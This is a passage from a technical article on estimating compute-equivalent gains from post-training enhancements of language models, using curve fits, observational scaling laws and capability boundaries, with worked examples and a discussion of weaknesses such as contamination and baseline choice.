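The bias probably runs in the opposite direction for the AlphaCode pair. The smaller model was trained on about 1,250 tokens per parameter and the larger on about 540. Both ratios are far above Chinchilla's, but the smaller model's is further from it, so this bias is more likely to make the estimate of 6 too low.

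### What a controlled experiment would need

Davidson and colleagues recommend experiments that use one model family, train every model compute-optimally, and fix the benchmarks in advance. A researcher would train unenhanced models at several closely spaced compute budgets to get tight bounds on either side of the enhanced score, then add one enhancement at a time and mark all the answers in the same way. Fixing the benchmarks in advance would stop researchers from choosing the most flattering results, and repeating the training runs would show whether a narrow lead was due to chance. The initial training would be expensive, but the same unenhanced models could serve as the baseline for many enhancements.

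Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* used a simple version of this design for changes to pretraining. It trained a small version of GPT-2 (about 165 million parameters) with and without particular algorithmic improvements, and measured the gain from the loss on a fixed collection of web text. Models of that size need little enough compute to be trained repeatedly, but they are less suitable for testing post-training enhancements, many of which work only on larger models. Small versions of Toolformer, for instance, had trouble learning to use their tools.

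## Fitting a curve across model sizes and reading off the gain

A pair of models shows only that the gain lies above or below some ratio. A curve fitted to the unenhanced scores can give a single figure, because it also covers the sizes that nobody trained. In the invented example from the previous sections, comparing pairs put the gain between 3 and 10. Interpolation narrows this down in four steps:

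1. Collect the scores of unenhanced models of several sizes, ideally from one family.
2. Fit a curve to score against the logarithm of training compute.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the enhanced score.
4. Divide by the base model's compute.

For a straight line, the last two steps reduce to one formula. If the enhancement adds Δ points and the line rises b points per order of magnitude, then

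log₁₀(CEG) = Δ / b

In the invented example, the enhancement adds 14 points and the line rises 20 points per order of magnitude of compute. The enhancement is therefore equivalent to 14 / 20 = 0.7 orders of magnitude more compute, which is a gain of 10^0.7, or about 5.

Davidson and colleagues ask for at least three unenhanced model sizes, and a simple curve that fits them well, before anyone uses this method. According to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), scaling studies of post-training often fit their curves to three to five models from one family, so the predictions hold only for the way that family was scaled up. Two of the best-known estimates in the 2023 survey rest on only two points.

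### Straight lines through two points

One of them concerns the verifier trained on human judgements of each step, a method called process supervision. The alternative, outcome supervision, judges the solution as a whole. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), process supervision beat outcome supervision by about 8 points on competition mathematics. To convert the 8 points, Davidson and colleagues used a larger model from the same paper, pretrained with roughly 200 times as much compute. With outcome supervision the smaller model scored 52 per cent and the larger one 72, so a 200-fold increase in compute was worth 20 points. On a logarithmic axis, 8 points is two fifths of that distance:

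CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The enhanced score of about 60 lies between the two measured scores, so the estimate doesn't require extrapolating the curve. It is still rough, because an improvement of 6 points would give a gain of 5, and one of 10 points would give 14. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. *Let's Verify Step by Step* trained its outcome verifiers either on final-answer checks or on the verdicts of a large process-supervised verifier. Training on the verdicts worked noticeably better, and the paper leaves open which version is the proper comparison. Davidson and colleagues used the stronger version as their baseline.

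The other two-point estimate is for LATS, the tree-search scaffold, on HotpotQA. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) describes HotpotQA as a test whose questions require information from two or more Wikipedia passages. LATS scored 71, which was 39 points higher than the 32 scored by ReAct, a simpler method in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching.

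For the slope, Davidson and colleagues turned to *FireAct* (2023), which reports 37.2 for GPT-4 and 22.4 for GPT-3.5 with plain prompting. By outside estimates GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train, so the slope is roughly 15 points per order of magnitude:

CEG = 10^(39/15) ≈ 400

Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because it uses only two data points. It also depends heavily on the prompt. *FireAct* tested the same two models with other prompts, and the gap between the models was 17 points with chain-of-thought prompting and 10.6 with ReAct. With those slopes, the 39-point improvement would be a compute-equivalent gain of about 200 or 4,800. The ReAct slope is arguably the right one, since ReAct is the baseline that LATS improved on.

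A different pair of models might give no slope. *ReAct* (2022) reports 29.4 on HotpotQA for the largest PaLM model and 30.8 for a version of GPT-3, although PaLM's pretraining used about eight times as much compute. The paper suggests that GPT-3 may have benefited from fine-tuning on human instructions. The 1.4-point gap is also well within what chance could produce on a sample of 500 questions.

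This method fails when the fitted line slopes downward, so that the larger model scores lower than the smaller one. For their second estimate of chain-of-thought prompting, Davidson and colleagues drew lines between the scores of models with 52 and 175 billion parameters on eight datasets. Seven of the gains were between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth dataset, a set of algebra questions called AQuA, the larger model scored below the smaller one and the formula returned 0.05. Taken literally, this means that chain-of-thought prompting made the model as bad as one trained with a twentieth of the compute, but the prompting had raised the score. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate meaningless.

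### How errors carry through

Because the formula gives the logarithm of the gain, modest errors in the score or slope become multiplicative errors in the result. Writing δ for a small error in a quantity,

δ log₁₀(CEG) ≈ δΔ / b − (Δ / b) × (δb / b)

The first term is the error in the score improvement divided by the slope. On HotpotQA, where the slope is 15 points per order of magnitude, an error of 3 points changes the gain by a factor of about 1.6. The second term is the relative error in the slope multiplied by the logarithm of the gain, so it is larger for larger gains. If the slope is wrong by 10 per cent, a gain of 8 changes by a factor of about 1.2 and a gain of 400 by a factor of 1.8.

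The same exponent magnifies differences between techniques. Lifland, Becker and Campos applied the slope of 15 to other scaffolds on HotpotQA in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a preliminary analysis that they say contains a lot of guesswork. ReAct added 9 points, which became a gain of 4. Reflexion, which has the model reflect on its failures and try again, added about three times as many points (29), but its gain was more than twenty times as large (86).

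### Why the shape of the curve matters

These calculations assume a straight line, but benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve. The usual choice is the logistic function, also called a sigmoid. With the score p written as a fraction, a steepness k and a midpoint m,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (log₁₀C − m)))

To find C′, turn this round and insert the enhanced score p*:

log₁₀C′ = m + (1/k) × ln(p* / (1 − p*))

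Suppose the true baseline is a logistic curve in log₁₀ FLOP, with a steepness of 1.5 and a midpoint of 24. An unenhanced model scores 18 per cent at 10²³ FLOP and 50 per cent at 10²⁴. An enhancement lifts the 10²³ FLOP model to 95 per cent. The baseline curve reaches that score at about 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain is about 920. A researcher with only the two unenhanced scores might draw a straight line through them, with a slope of about 32 points per order of magnitude, and estimate a gain of about 260.

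The table shows what happens if the enhanced score is 3 points lower or higher.

| Enhanced score | Gain from the logistic curve | Gain from the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | About 425 | About 210 |
| 95% | About 920 | About 260 |
| 98% | About 3,900 | About 325 |

The straight line looks more stable only because it ignores the 100 per cent ceiling, which it would cross at a gain of about 375. The logistic curve flattens near the ceiling. At 95 per cent it rises only about 7 points per order of magnitude of compute, compared with 37.5 at its midpoint, so small score differences near the top correspond to large differences in compute. An error of 3 points is quite ordinary, because a score of 95 per cent on a 200-question test has a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance alone.

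Near the bottom of the S, a straight line errs in the other direction. On the same curve, models trained with 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP score 1.1 and 4.7 per cent. If an enhancement raises the smaller model's score to 15 per cent, the line through these two scores gives a gain of about 6,500. The logistic curve gives about 70, because it gets steeper above 10²² FLOP.

### The Minerva estimates

Something like this probably happened with Minerva, the version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on cleaned scientific text. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from fine-tuning alone and from fine-tuning with majority voting by fitting straight lines to the scores of the unenhanced PaLM models. The benchmarks included OCWCourses, a set of university course problems, and MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

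| Benchmark | Gain from fine-tuning alone | Gain with majority voting added |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |

The gains from fine-tuning, as measured on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, are credible. On both tests, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which used about nine times the compute, and a gain of 5 is consistent with that result.

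On MATH, the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, beat the largest PaLM, so the line had to extend past every model used to fit it. Measured from the 8-billion-parameter model's compute, a gain of 1,700 implies a PaLM trained with about 25 times the largest PaLM's compute. A gain of 1,200,000 implies about 18,000 times the largest PaLM's compute, or roughly 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is hundreds of times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025.

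The baseline model's score was also too low for a reliable fit. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Minerva, reports that the 8-billion-parameter PaLM solved 1.5 per cent of the MATH problems. That score is at the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve, where a fitted straight line has too shallow a slope. Using three model sizes, as the survey's rule requires, does not fix this if all three lie on the flat part.

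Majority voting alone accounts for a factor of about 700 on MATH, the ratio of the two figures. If both figures started from the same base model, voting less than doubled the improvement in the score, since the logarithm of the gain rose from 3.2 to 6.1. Lifland and colleagues estimated the gain from majority voting on five other mathematics and science benchmarks, using two Google models whose compute differed by a factor of seven. On GSM8K, for example, voting added 10.6 points to the smaller model's score, and the two models were 39.4 points apart, so the gain was 7^(10.6/39.4), or about 1.7. All five gains were between about 1.4 and 2. Voting may well help more on MATH, but its gain there is very unlikely to be 400 times larger.

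Davidson and colleagues call some of the Minerva estimates implausibly high and conclude that the straight line does not capture how scores scale. Their summary table nevertheless lists a gain of over 2,000 for the combination on two mathematics benchmarks. This figure can only come from the fitted lines, because the ratio between the largest and smallest PaLM models is only 67.

### An S-curve for HumanEval

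Lifland and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the scores of eleven unenhanced models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems marked by running the code. The models ranged from GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, which scored 6.4 per cent, to GPT-4. The curve has a steepness of 1.164 and a midpoint of 3.60. These values match the data if compute is counted in units of 10²¹ FLOP, so the curve passes 50 per cent at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

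With LATS, GPT-4's score rose from 79 to 94.4 per cent. If C is also read off the curve, the midpoint cancels and only the steepness matters:

log₁₀(CEG) = [ln(0.944 / 0.056) − ln(0.79 / 0.21)] / 1.164 ≈ 1.29

The gain is therefore about 19, close to the roughly 20 that Lifland and colleagues give. But the 79 is an average of four published scores for GPT-4 without a scaffold, which range from 67 to 87. Using the lowest score would raise the gain to about 66, and using the highest would reduce it to about 6. The papers tested nominally the same model on the same benchmark, so this error comes entirely from measuring p.

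The gain also depends on which compute figure is used as the divisor. The survey's formula divides by the base model's actual compute, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which would give a gain of 53. This is higher than the gain from reading both compute values off the fitted curve, because GPT-4 scores 79 per cent and the curve predicts only 69 per cent at that compute. An average model on the curve would need 2.7 times as much compute to score 79. Dividing by actual compute therefore counts GPT-4's advantage as part of the gain from LATS, and an enhancement that did nothing would appear to have a gain of 2.7. Reading both values off the curve avoids this problem, provided that GPT-4 would keep the same advantage at larger sizes.

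The curve fits some other models less closely. It gives 44 per cent at the compute of the largest PaLM, which scored 26 per cent. The eleven models came from several developers and differed in data and methods as well as compute.

### How well compute predicts scores

Scores that cover many tasks show less scatter. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2023) examined 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, across five orders of magnitude of compute, and found that overall performance changed fairly smoothly with scale, consistent with an S-curve. Owen (2024), the published version, measured the errors from extrapolating across one order of magnitude of compute. The typical error was 6 points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult and varied tasks, and 18 points for single tasks from the wider BIG-Bench collection.

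On a benchmark where scores rise 15 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, an error of 6 points changes the estimated gain by a factor of 2.5, and an error of 18 points changes it by a factor of 16. Estimates for post-training enhancements usually rely on single benchmarks, where extrapolation is least accurate.

Scores on many tasks also do not follow a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores relate to pretraining loss. After a suitable transformation of the scores, a linear law fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists studies in which scores fell as models grew, or fell and then recovered. It concludes that better-chosen metrics reduce these irregularities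 but do not remove them.

A curve that falls and then rises reaches the same score at more than one amount of compute, so its inverse is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues found that such dips are more common among models with only pretraining. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, inverts a curve of score against spending on an AI agent. It defines the cost of a target score as the least spending that reaches it. The same rule suits CEG, which already defines C as the least compute that could produce a score.

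Pretraining loss is much more regular than task scores, so some researchers predict the scores in two steps. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first predict a loss from model and data size and then a task score from that loss, because the usual power laws do not describe task scores accurately. Reading a gain off such a curve means inverting both steps. If S gives the score for each value of the loss, and the loss follows the power law with floor L∞ and constants A and α from the first section, then

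C′ = [A / (S⁻¹(p*) − L∞)]^(1/α)

The gain is sensitive to errors in the loss because the exponent is small. With no floor and the α of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, C′ varies as the loss to the power of −20, so a 1 per cent error in the loss changes the gain by about 22 per cent. The link between loss and score also has limits. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work showing that it holds across changes in model size, architecture and how text is split into tokens, as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

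For changes to pretraining itself, researchers can use loss instead of task scores. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) tested optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. They trained models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter, and read compute multipliers off fitted loss curves. Their best optimiser reached a multiplier of up to 1.4, a difference that the noise in most benchmark scores would easily hide. The project used the equivalent of about 22 years of computing time on one high-end chip.

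Even with loss, the assumed shape of the curve affects the result. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which compares variants of a model by the number of ordinary training steps they are worth, uses a power law without a floor. This gives a finite number of steps for any positive loss, including losses that more training might never reach. The paper's confidence intervals cover variation between training runs of the new method but leave out uncertainty in the baseline. An interval calculated this way for a CEG would be too narrow, especially with a baseline of three or four models.

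### Epoch AI's study of reasoning models

The most prominent recent use of curve fitting is Epoch AI's 2025 study of the gain from training models to reason at length. Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It fitted a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models as a function of their pretraining compute, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test; the hardest level of MATH; and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition.

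On GPQA Diamond, the gain for o1-high, the version set to reason longest, was about 9. Across the other OpenAI models and benchmarks, and a second set of estimates for Anthropic's Claude models, the gains ranged from 1 (no improvement) to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Others have quoted only the central estimate. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, for example, gives the gain on these benchmarks as 10x.

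The Claude estimates compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its October 2024 version, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI assumes that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added, partly because Anthropic described it as an upgraded version. Users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without "extended thinking", a mode in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. This makes it possible to split the gain in two:

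(gain with extended thinking) = (gain without it) × (further gain from thinking longer)

Epoch AI found that the two factors on the right were roughly equal. Because they multiply, each would be about 3.2 for a total gain of 10. The estimate of the gain from thinking longer is more reliable, because both modes use the same model and the base model's compute cancels out. The gain without extended thinking would also include any other improvement that Anthropic made between the two versions.

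The split also does not cleanly separate training compute from inference compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. Some of the gain credited to training may therefore come from longer answers. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly anyway.

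The sigmoid fit is also biased, because it attributes all the improvement in OpenAI's later models to compute, when those models also used better pretraining methods. This makes the curve too steep and the estimated gain too low. For example, if each new model used ten times as much compute and better methods had the effect of another threefold increase, every tenfold step on the axis would represent a 30-fold improvement. A measured gain of 9 would then correspond to about 26 with pretraining methods held fixed.

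The compute used for reasoning training matters less. Epoch AI assumes that it added less than 20 per cent to the total for the models in the study. Developers rarely disclose the figure, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate that reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1, which scores similarly to o1, used about 20 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Counting 20 per cent more compute would reduce a gain of 9 to 7.5.

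The shortage of data is a more serious weakness. The Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families had too few usable models for a good fit, and Llama had no clear reasoning version. DeepSeek had also trained the supposedly unenhanced DeepSeek-V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model. Some benchmark questions may also have appeared in the models' training data.

Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain but considers them fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement, at least on some benchmarks. It suggests that the gain is plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer architecture, though a central estimate of 10 is below the 20 to 50 that Sanderson and colleagues found for the transformer on translation. It also cautions that very large gains may correspond to a pretraining run that nobody could carry out, since there isn't enough text to train a leading model with many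 orders of magnitude more compute. Developers could fill the gap with synthetic data, but that would probably change the curve.

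## Estimating gains from many model families at once

Few model families come in enough sizes to fit a reliable curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto typically needed at least five models to extrapolate from a single family, and the accuracy still depended heavily on the set-up. The Qwen1.5 and OPT families, for example, each gave a good forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

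Pooling families gives many more data points, but developers get very different results from similar amounts of compute. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scores 31 per cent on MMLU, not far above guessing. Qwen1.5-14B took slightly less compute, 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and scores 69 per cent. According to *Sloth* (2024), which proposes another way of pooling families, such differences are why a single scaling law usually fails to predict scores across all models.

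### From benchmark scores to equivalent FLOP

Ruan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all model families share the same few underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. They start with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others, so the eight scores contain much of the same information. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of scores that differ most between models. The first of these sums, or components, accounts for nearly 80 per cent of the variation and is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. Together the three account for about 97 per cent of the variation, and Ruan and colleagues use them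 to measure a model's capability, written S.

Within a family f, each capability measure rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f

Each model family f has its own slope θ_f and starting level ν_f, which together describe its efficiency. Within a family, the line explains more than 90 per cent of the variation in the first component. It fits the other two components less closely.

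A logistic curve then links the capabilities to the score Y on whatever task the researcher wants to study:

Y ≈ σ(β·S + α), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here β·S is a weighted sum of the three capability measures. The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family, and the formula does not include compute, so the curve can be fitted to all the models, including those whose developers never disclosed their training compute.

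The last step puts compute back in. Ruan and colleagues choose a reference family, Llama-2, and fit a straight line to its models, with slope w and intercept b, that relates β·S + α to log C. Reading this line backwards gives any other model's "equivalent FLOP":

log C̄ = (β·S + α − b) / w

C̄ is the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match the other model on that task. It closely resembles the C′ in the definition of CEG, but it comes from comparing whole models rather than one model with and without an enhancement. The line is based on only three models, because Llama-2 comes in three sizes.

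Microsoft trained Phi-2 with 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. On GSM8K with plain prompting, the published coefficients give it an equivalent of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the reference family, or 27 times as much. Some of that efficiency is only apparent, because Phi's developers trained it partly on text generated by another model, and the training figure leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

### The test on chain-of-thought prompting

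To study an enhancement, Ruan and colleagues fit one curve to the models' scores without it and another to their scores with it. They tested this on GSM8K, after removing it from the benchmarks that define the capability measures. Plain prompting gave each model a few solved examples without reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting gave it eight examples with the reasoning written out. Self-consistency took the majority answer from five chains of thought per question.

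They fitted the curves only to models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2, 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. That left 47 models for fitting and 30 stronger ones for testing. The curves predicted the stronger models' scores well under all three conditions, and better than curves based directly on training compute or model size. Scores rose much more steeply with chain-of-thought prompting than without it, but adding self-consistency changed the slope very little.

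Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, though those for plain prompting were somewhat off. Training compute alone predicted BIG-Bench Hard scores reasonably well, perhaps because averaging over many tasks removes noise.

The method also needs fairly few models. Twelve well-chosen models, from families such as Llama-2, Llama-3, DeepSeek-Coder and Falcon, reproduced the main trends on GSM8K. Models picked at random reproduced them much less accurately.

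### Reading a gain off two curves

Ruan and colleagues describe the difference between the curves but do not calculate a compute-equivalent gain. Their published coefficients are enough to do so. With C in units of 10²¹ FLOP of Llama-2 compute, the three curves are:

- plain prompting: ln(Y / (1 − Y)) = 1.09 × log₁₀C − 4.77
- chain of thought: ln(Y / (1 − Y)) = 2.04 × log₁₀C − 5.53
- chain of thought with self-consistency: ln(Y / (1 − Y)) = 2.19 × log₁₀C − 5.74

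Setting the plain-prompting curve at C′ equal to the chain-of-thought curve at C, and solving for C′ / C, gives

log₁₀(CEG) = (0.95 × log₁₀C − 0.76) / 1.09

The table applies this to the three Llama-2 models. The scores are values on the fitted curves, and both gains are relative to plain prompting.

| Model | Plain prompting | Chain of thought | With self-consistency | Gain from chain of thought | Gain from both |
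|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6.5% | 16.7% | 17.9% | About 10 | About 11 |
| Llama-2 13B | 8.5% | 25.8% | 28.1% | About 16 | About 21 |
| Llama-2 70B | 17.0% | 60.7% | 66.0% | About 71 | About 115 |

The estimate for the 7-billion-parameter model is the most credible. It puts C′ at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly what Meta used for the 70-billion-parameter model, so the plain-prompting curve only has to be accurate at a scale that real models have reached. For the 70-billion-parameter model, C′ is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 700 times the compute of the largest model used in the fit. The gain of 71 depends entirely on extending the plain-prompting curve, which also did worst on newer models.

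The choice of baseline matters for self-consistency too. If the baseline is a model that already uses chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency has a gain of 1.1 for the smallest Llama-2 and 1.3 for the largest, slightly below the 1.4 to 2 that Lifland and colleagues found for majority voting. If the baseline is plain prompting, adding self-consistency raises the largest model's total gain from 71 to 115, a factor of 1.6. This factor is larger because the plain-prompting curve is shallower, so the same improvement in score corresponds to more compute.

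These calculations work for Llama-2 because its equivalent FLOP is close to its actual compute on every task. Other models' positions on the axis vary because the weights β change with the task and the prompt. Phi-2 is equivalent to a Llama-2 model with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP under plain prompting and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP under chain-of-thought prompting. Using the first figure on both curves gives a gain of about 53. Using Phi-2's own predicted chain-of-thought score gives a gain of about 217, although this also requires a long extrapolation.

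The chain-of-thought curve gives much more weight than the plain-prompting curve to the second and third capability components. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the component analysis with post-trained models on a later set of benchmarks, only the first component clearly rose with compute. If the other two depend mostly on choices such as how much code goes into the training data, expressing them in FLOP is less meaningful.

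Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, argue that Ruan and colleagues' approach is hard to interpret, fits poorly and predicts weakly because it has a separate scaling coefficient for every pair of family and benchmark. In their alternative, each family has its own starting level of skill, but model size and training data add to that skill at the same rate in every family. In the simplest case, with one skill and compute as the only input, one family is more efficient than another by the same factor at every scale. That would make gains easier to transfer between families, and even a family with one or two models could be placed on the curve. But the factor is constant only because the model assumes the same rate for every family, and a technique such as training on synthetic text may well help small models more than large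 ones.

### A boundary instead of an average

Ruan and colleagues' curves describe the score to expect from a model with given capabilities. The S-curve of Zhang and colleagues instead marks the score that only the top 2 per cent of post-trained models exceed, which they call the capability boundary. With z as the logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute, it is

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × z)

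where y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and b cannot be negative. An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the data. Zhang and colleagues instead penalise a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02), which pushes the curve up until about 98 per cent of the models lie underneath.

They prefer this to the highest score at each level of compute, which tends to rise simply because more people try and can be distorted by a single odd result. For example, one model built on Llama-3.2-1B, whose name includes the word "Benchmaxx", scores 83 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model with the same base scores 36 per cent.

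About 5,000 of the models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested open models under uniform conditions until March 2025. Zhang and colleagues themselves tested another 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods, fitted the boundary to the models from one period and counted how many from the next fell below it.

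The share stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent on four of the six benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, the multi-step reasoning test MUSR, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The boundary moved upwards on the hardest level of MATH and, to a lesser extent, on the instruction-following test IFEval. Among the newly tested models, the rise on MATH was mainly at high compute.

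The stability is less impressive than it may seem, because a horizontal line that ignores compute also does fairly well. Its average error in coverage was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. On a measure that also counts how far scores lie from the boundary, the S-curve's error was about a fifth lower than the horizontal line's.

In a separate fit to model size and release date, the estimated boundary on MATH for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Some of the increase is presumably due to longer pretraining, since a newer model of the same size may have used much more compute.

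### What a boundary does to the gain

CEG requires a baseline without the enhancement, but the capability boundary already includes the best post-training that many developers found. Suppose an enhancement raises the score of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP from 20 to 40 per cent on the hardest level of MATH. If scores without the enhancement rise with compute, the gain is above 1. But the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP is 54 per cent, higher than the enhanced model's score, so using the boundary as the baseline would give a gain below 1.

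A boundary is therefore a suitable baseline for the narrower question of how much an enhancement adds to the best existing practice. An average curve for base models is closer to the original definition. The choice of baseline matters most on MATH and IFEval, where base models score far below the boundary, and least on MMLU-Pro, where they score close to it. Zhang and colleagues measure the gap between base models and the boundary in score points and do not convert it into compute.

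The boundary's shift over time does not isolate the gain from better post-training either, because later periods also contain newer base models. For example, Qwen2.5-14B is the base of 185 models in the last period but hardly appears in the first two.

A boundary can't always be used to estimate a gain, because scores don't always rise with compute. On the leaderboard's first set of benchmarks, which included GSM8K, scores had stopped improving by the third period, and extra compute made little difference on any of them except MMLU. For leading models, many of them closed, Zhang and colleagues found that scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond but not on the hardest level of MATH or the mock AIME. Epoch AI used the same three benchmarks to estimate the gain from reasoning training, but fitted its curves to OpenAI's models alone. Scores can evidently rise with compute among one developer's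 models even when there is no clear trend across many developers' models.

### Weaknesses in public data

Neither set of models is a random sample. Llama-3-8B was the base of 167 leaderboard models in the first period, while the much larger Llama-3-70B was the base of only 26. If people put less effort into fine-tuning large models, the boundary will be too low at the high-compute end, which makes the curve too shallow and the estimated gains too large. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an underrepresented family could also lie above their boundary. Their additional models provide some reassurance because, except on MATH, most of the best scores still fell below the boundary. But they chose many of those models by the number of "likes" on Hugging Face, the site that hosts them, so popular models dominate that sample as well.

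Contamination, where test questions leak into the training data, can distort the gain far more. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pretrained models on text containing different numbers of copies of the MATH test set, then estimated how much compute an uncontaminated model would need to match them. A single copy brought almost every model's loss on the test below the estimated floor for clean training. If the fitted curve is right, an uncontaminated model could not match those models with any finite amount of compute. This result is for loss, not the share of problems solved, and more training on fresh text weakened the effect, but it shows how a little leaked data could be mistaken for an enormous enhancement.

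Ruan and colleagues leave contamination out of their assumptions and list this as a limitation. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, by checking whether models released after the questions became public scored higher than their results on an older test would predict. Across 90 models, they found a small increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), but a modest effect remains possible.

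A model can also benefit from practice on similar tasks without having seen the test questions. One remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice material before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that for reasoning tasks the results then depend heavily on the material chosen. For example, MMLU's official training set mostly tests reading comprehension rather than the general knowledge that the benchmark tests.

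Undisclosed compute is a smaller problem for observational scaling laws than for boundaries. Ruan and colleagues can place GPT-4 on a Llama-2 axis from its benchmark scores alone, and a gain read entirely from that axis doesn't require OpenAI's figures. For their boundaries, Zhang and colleagues need a compute figure for every base model. Their leaderboard data include 288 models built on Mistral 7B. Ruan and colleagues list no training compute for Mistral 7B, so those models' positions presumably rest on an outside estimate, and an error in it would shift all 288 points in the same direction.

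The label "base model" is also becoming less reliable. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, notes that developers often mix instructions and answers into the pretraining data, and cites evidence that adding worked reasoning there improves a model even after post-training. It still distinguishes the two stages, because developers select post-training examples for correctness but do not deliberately remove faulty reasoning from pretraining text. The baseline for CEG may therefore already include part of the enhancement, in which case fine-tuning on instructions will appear to add less than it would to a model trained on ordinary text.

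*It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model with no separate post-training stage. It was pretrained entirely on synthetic text that includes instructions, answer formats and reasoning. Two otherwise identical models, one pretrained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents, could not produce valid multiple-choice answers until they were fine-tuned, which added about 0.2 per cent to their compute. Even then they scored 11 to 17 points lower than the synthetic-data model. Retraining the synthetic-data model without the reasoning lowered its multiple-choice score only slightly, from 42.2 to 41.8 per cent, but lowered its score on open-ended questions from 24.3 to 22.0. Measuring what the reasoning contributed required this second pretraining run because there was no earlier version of the model to use as a baseline.

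## Why one enhancement has different gains on different tasks

When the baseline curve is straight, the base-10 logarithm of the gain is the number of points the enhancement adds (Δ) divided by the number that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds (b). Both depend on the task. Suppose an enhancement adds 10 points on each of two tests. On the first, unenhanced models improve by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, so the gain is 10^(10/10), or 10. On the second, they improve by only 2 points, so the gain is 10^(10/2), or 100,000. The gains differ only because extra pretraining compute helps less on the second test.

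The larger figure is valid, because a developer who wanted those 10 points from pretraining alone would need 100,000 times the compute if the line held that far. But a high gain can mean either that the enhancement is very good or that pretraining is very bad at the task, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. Lifland and colleagues suggest that some very high gains may still be meaningful, because language models may lack certain abilities, such as long-term planning, that enhancements improve much more than scale does.

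### The spread within single techniques

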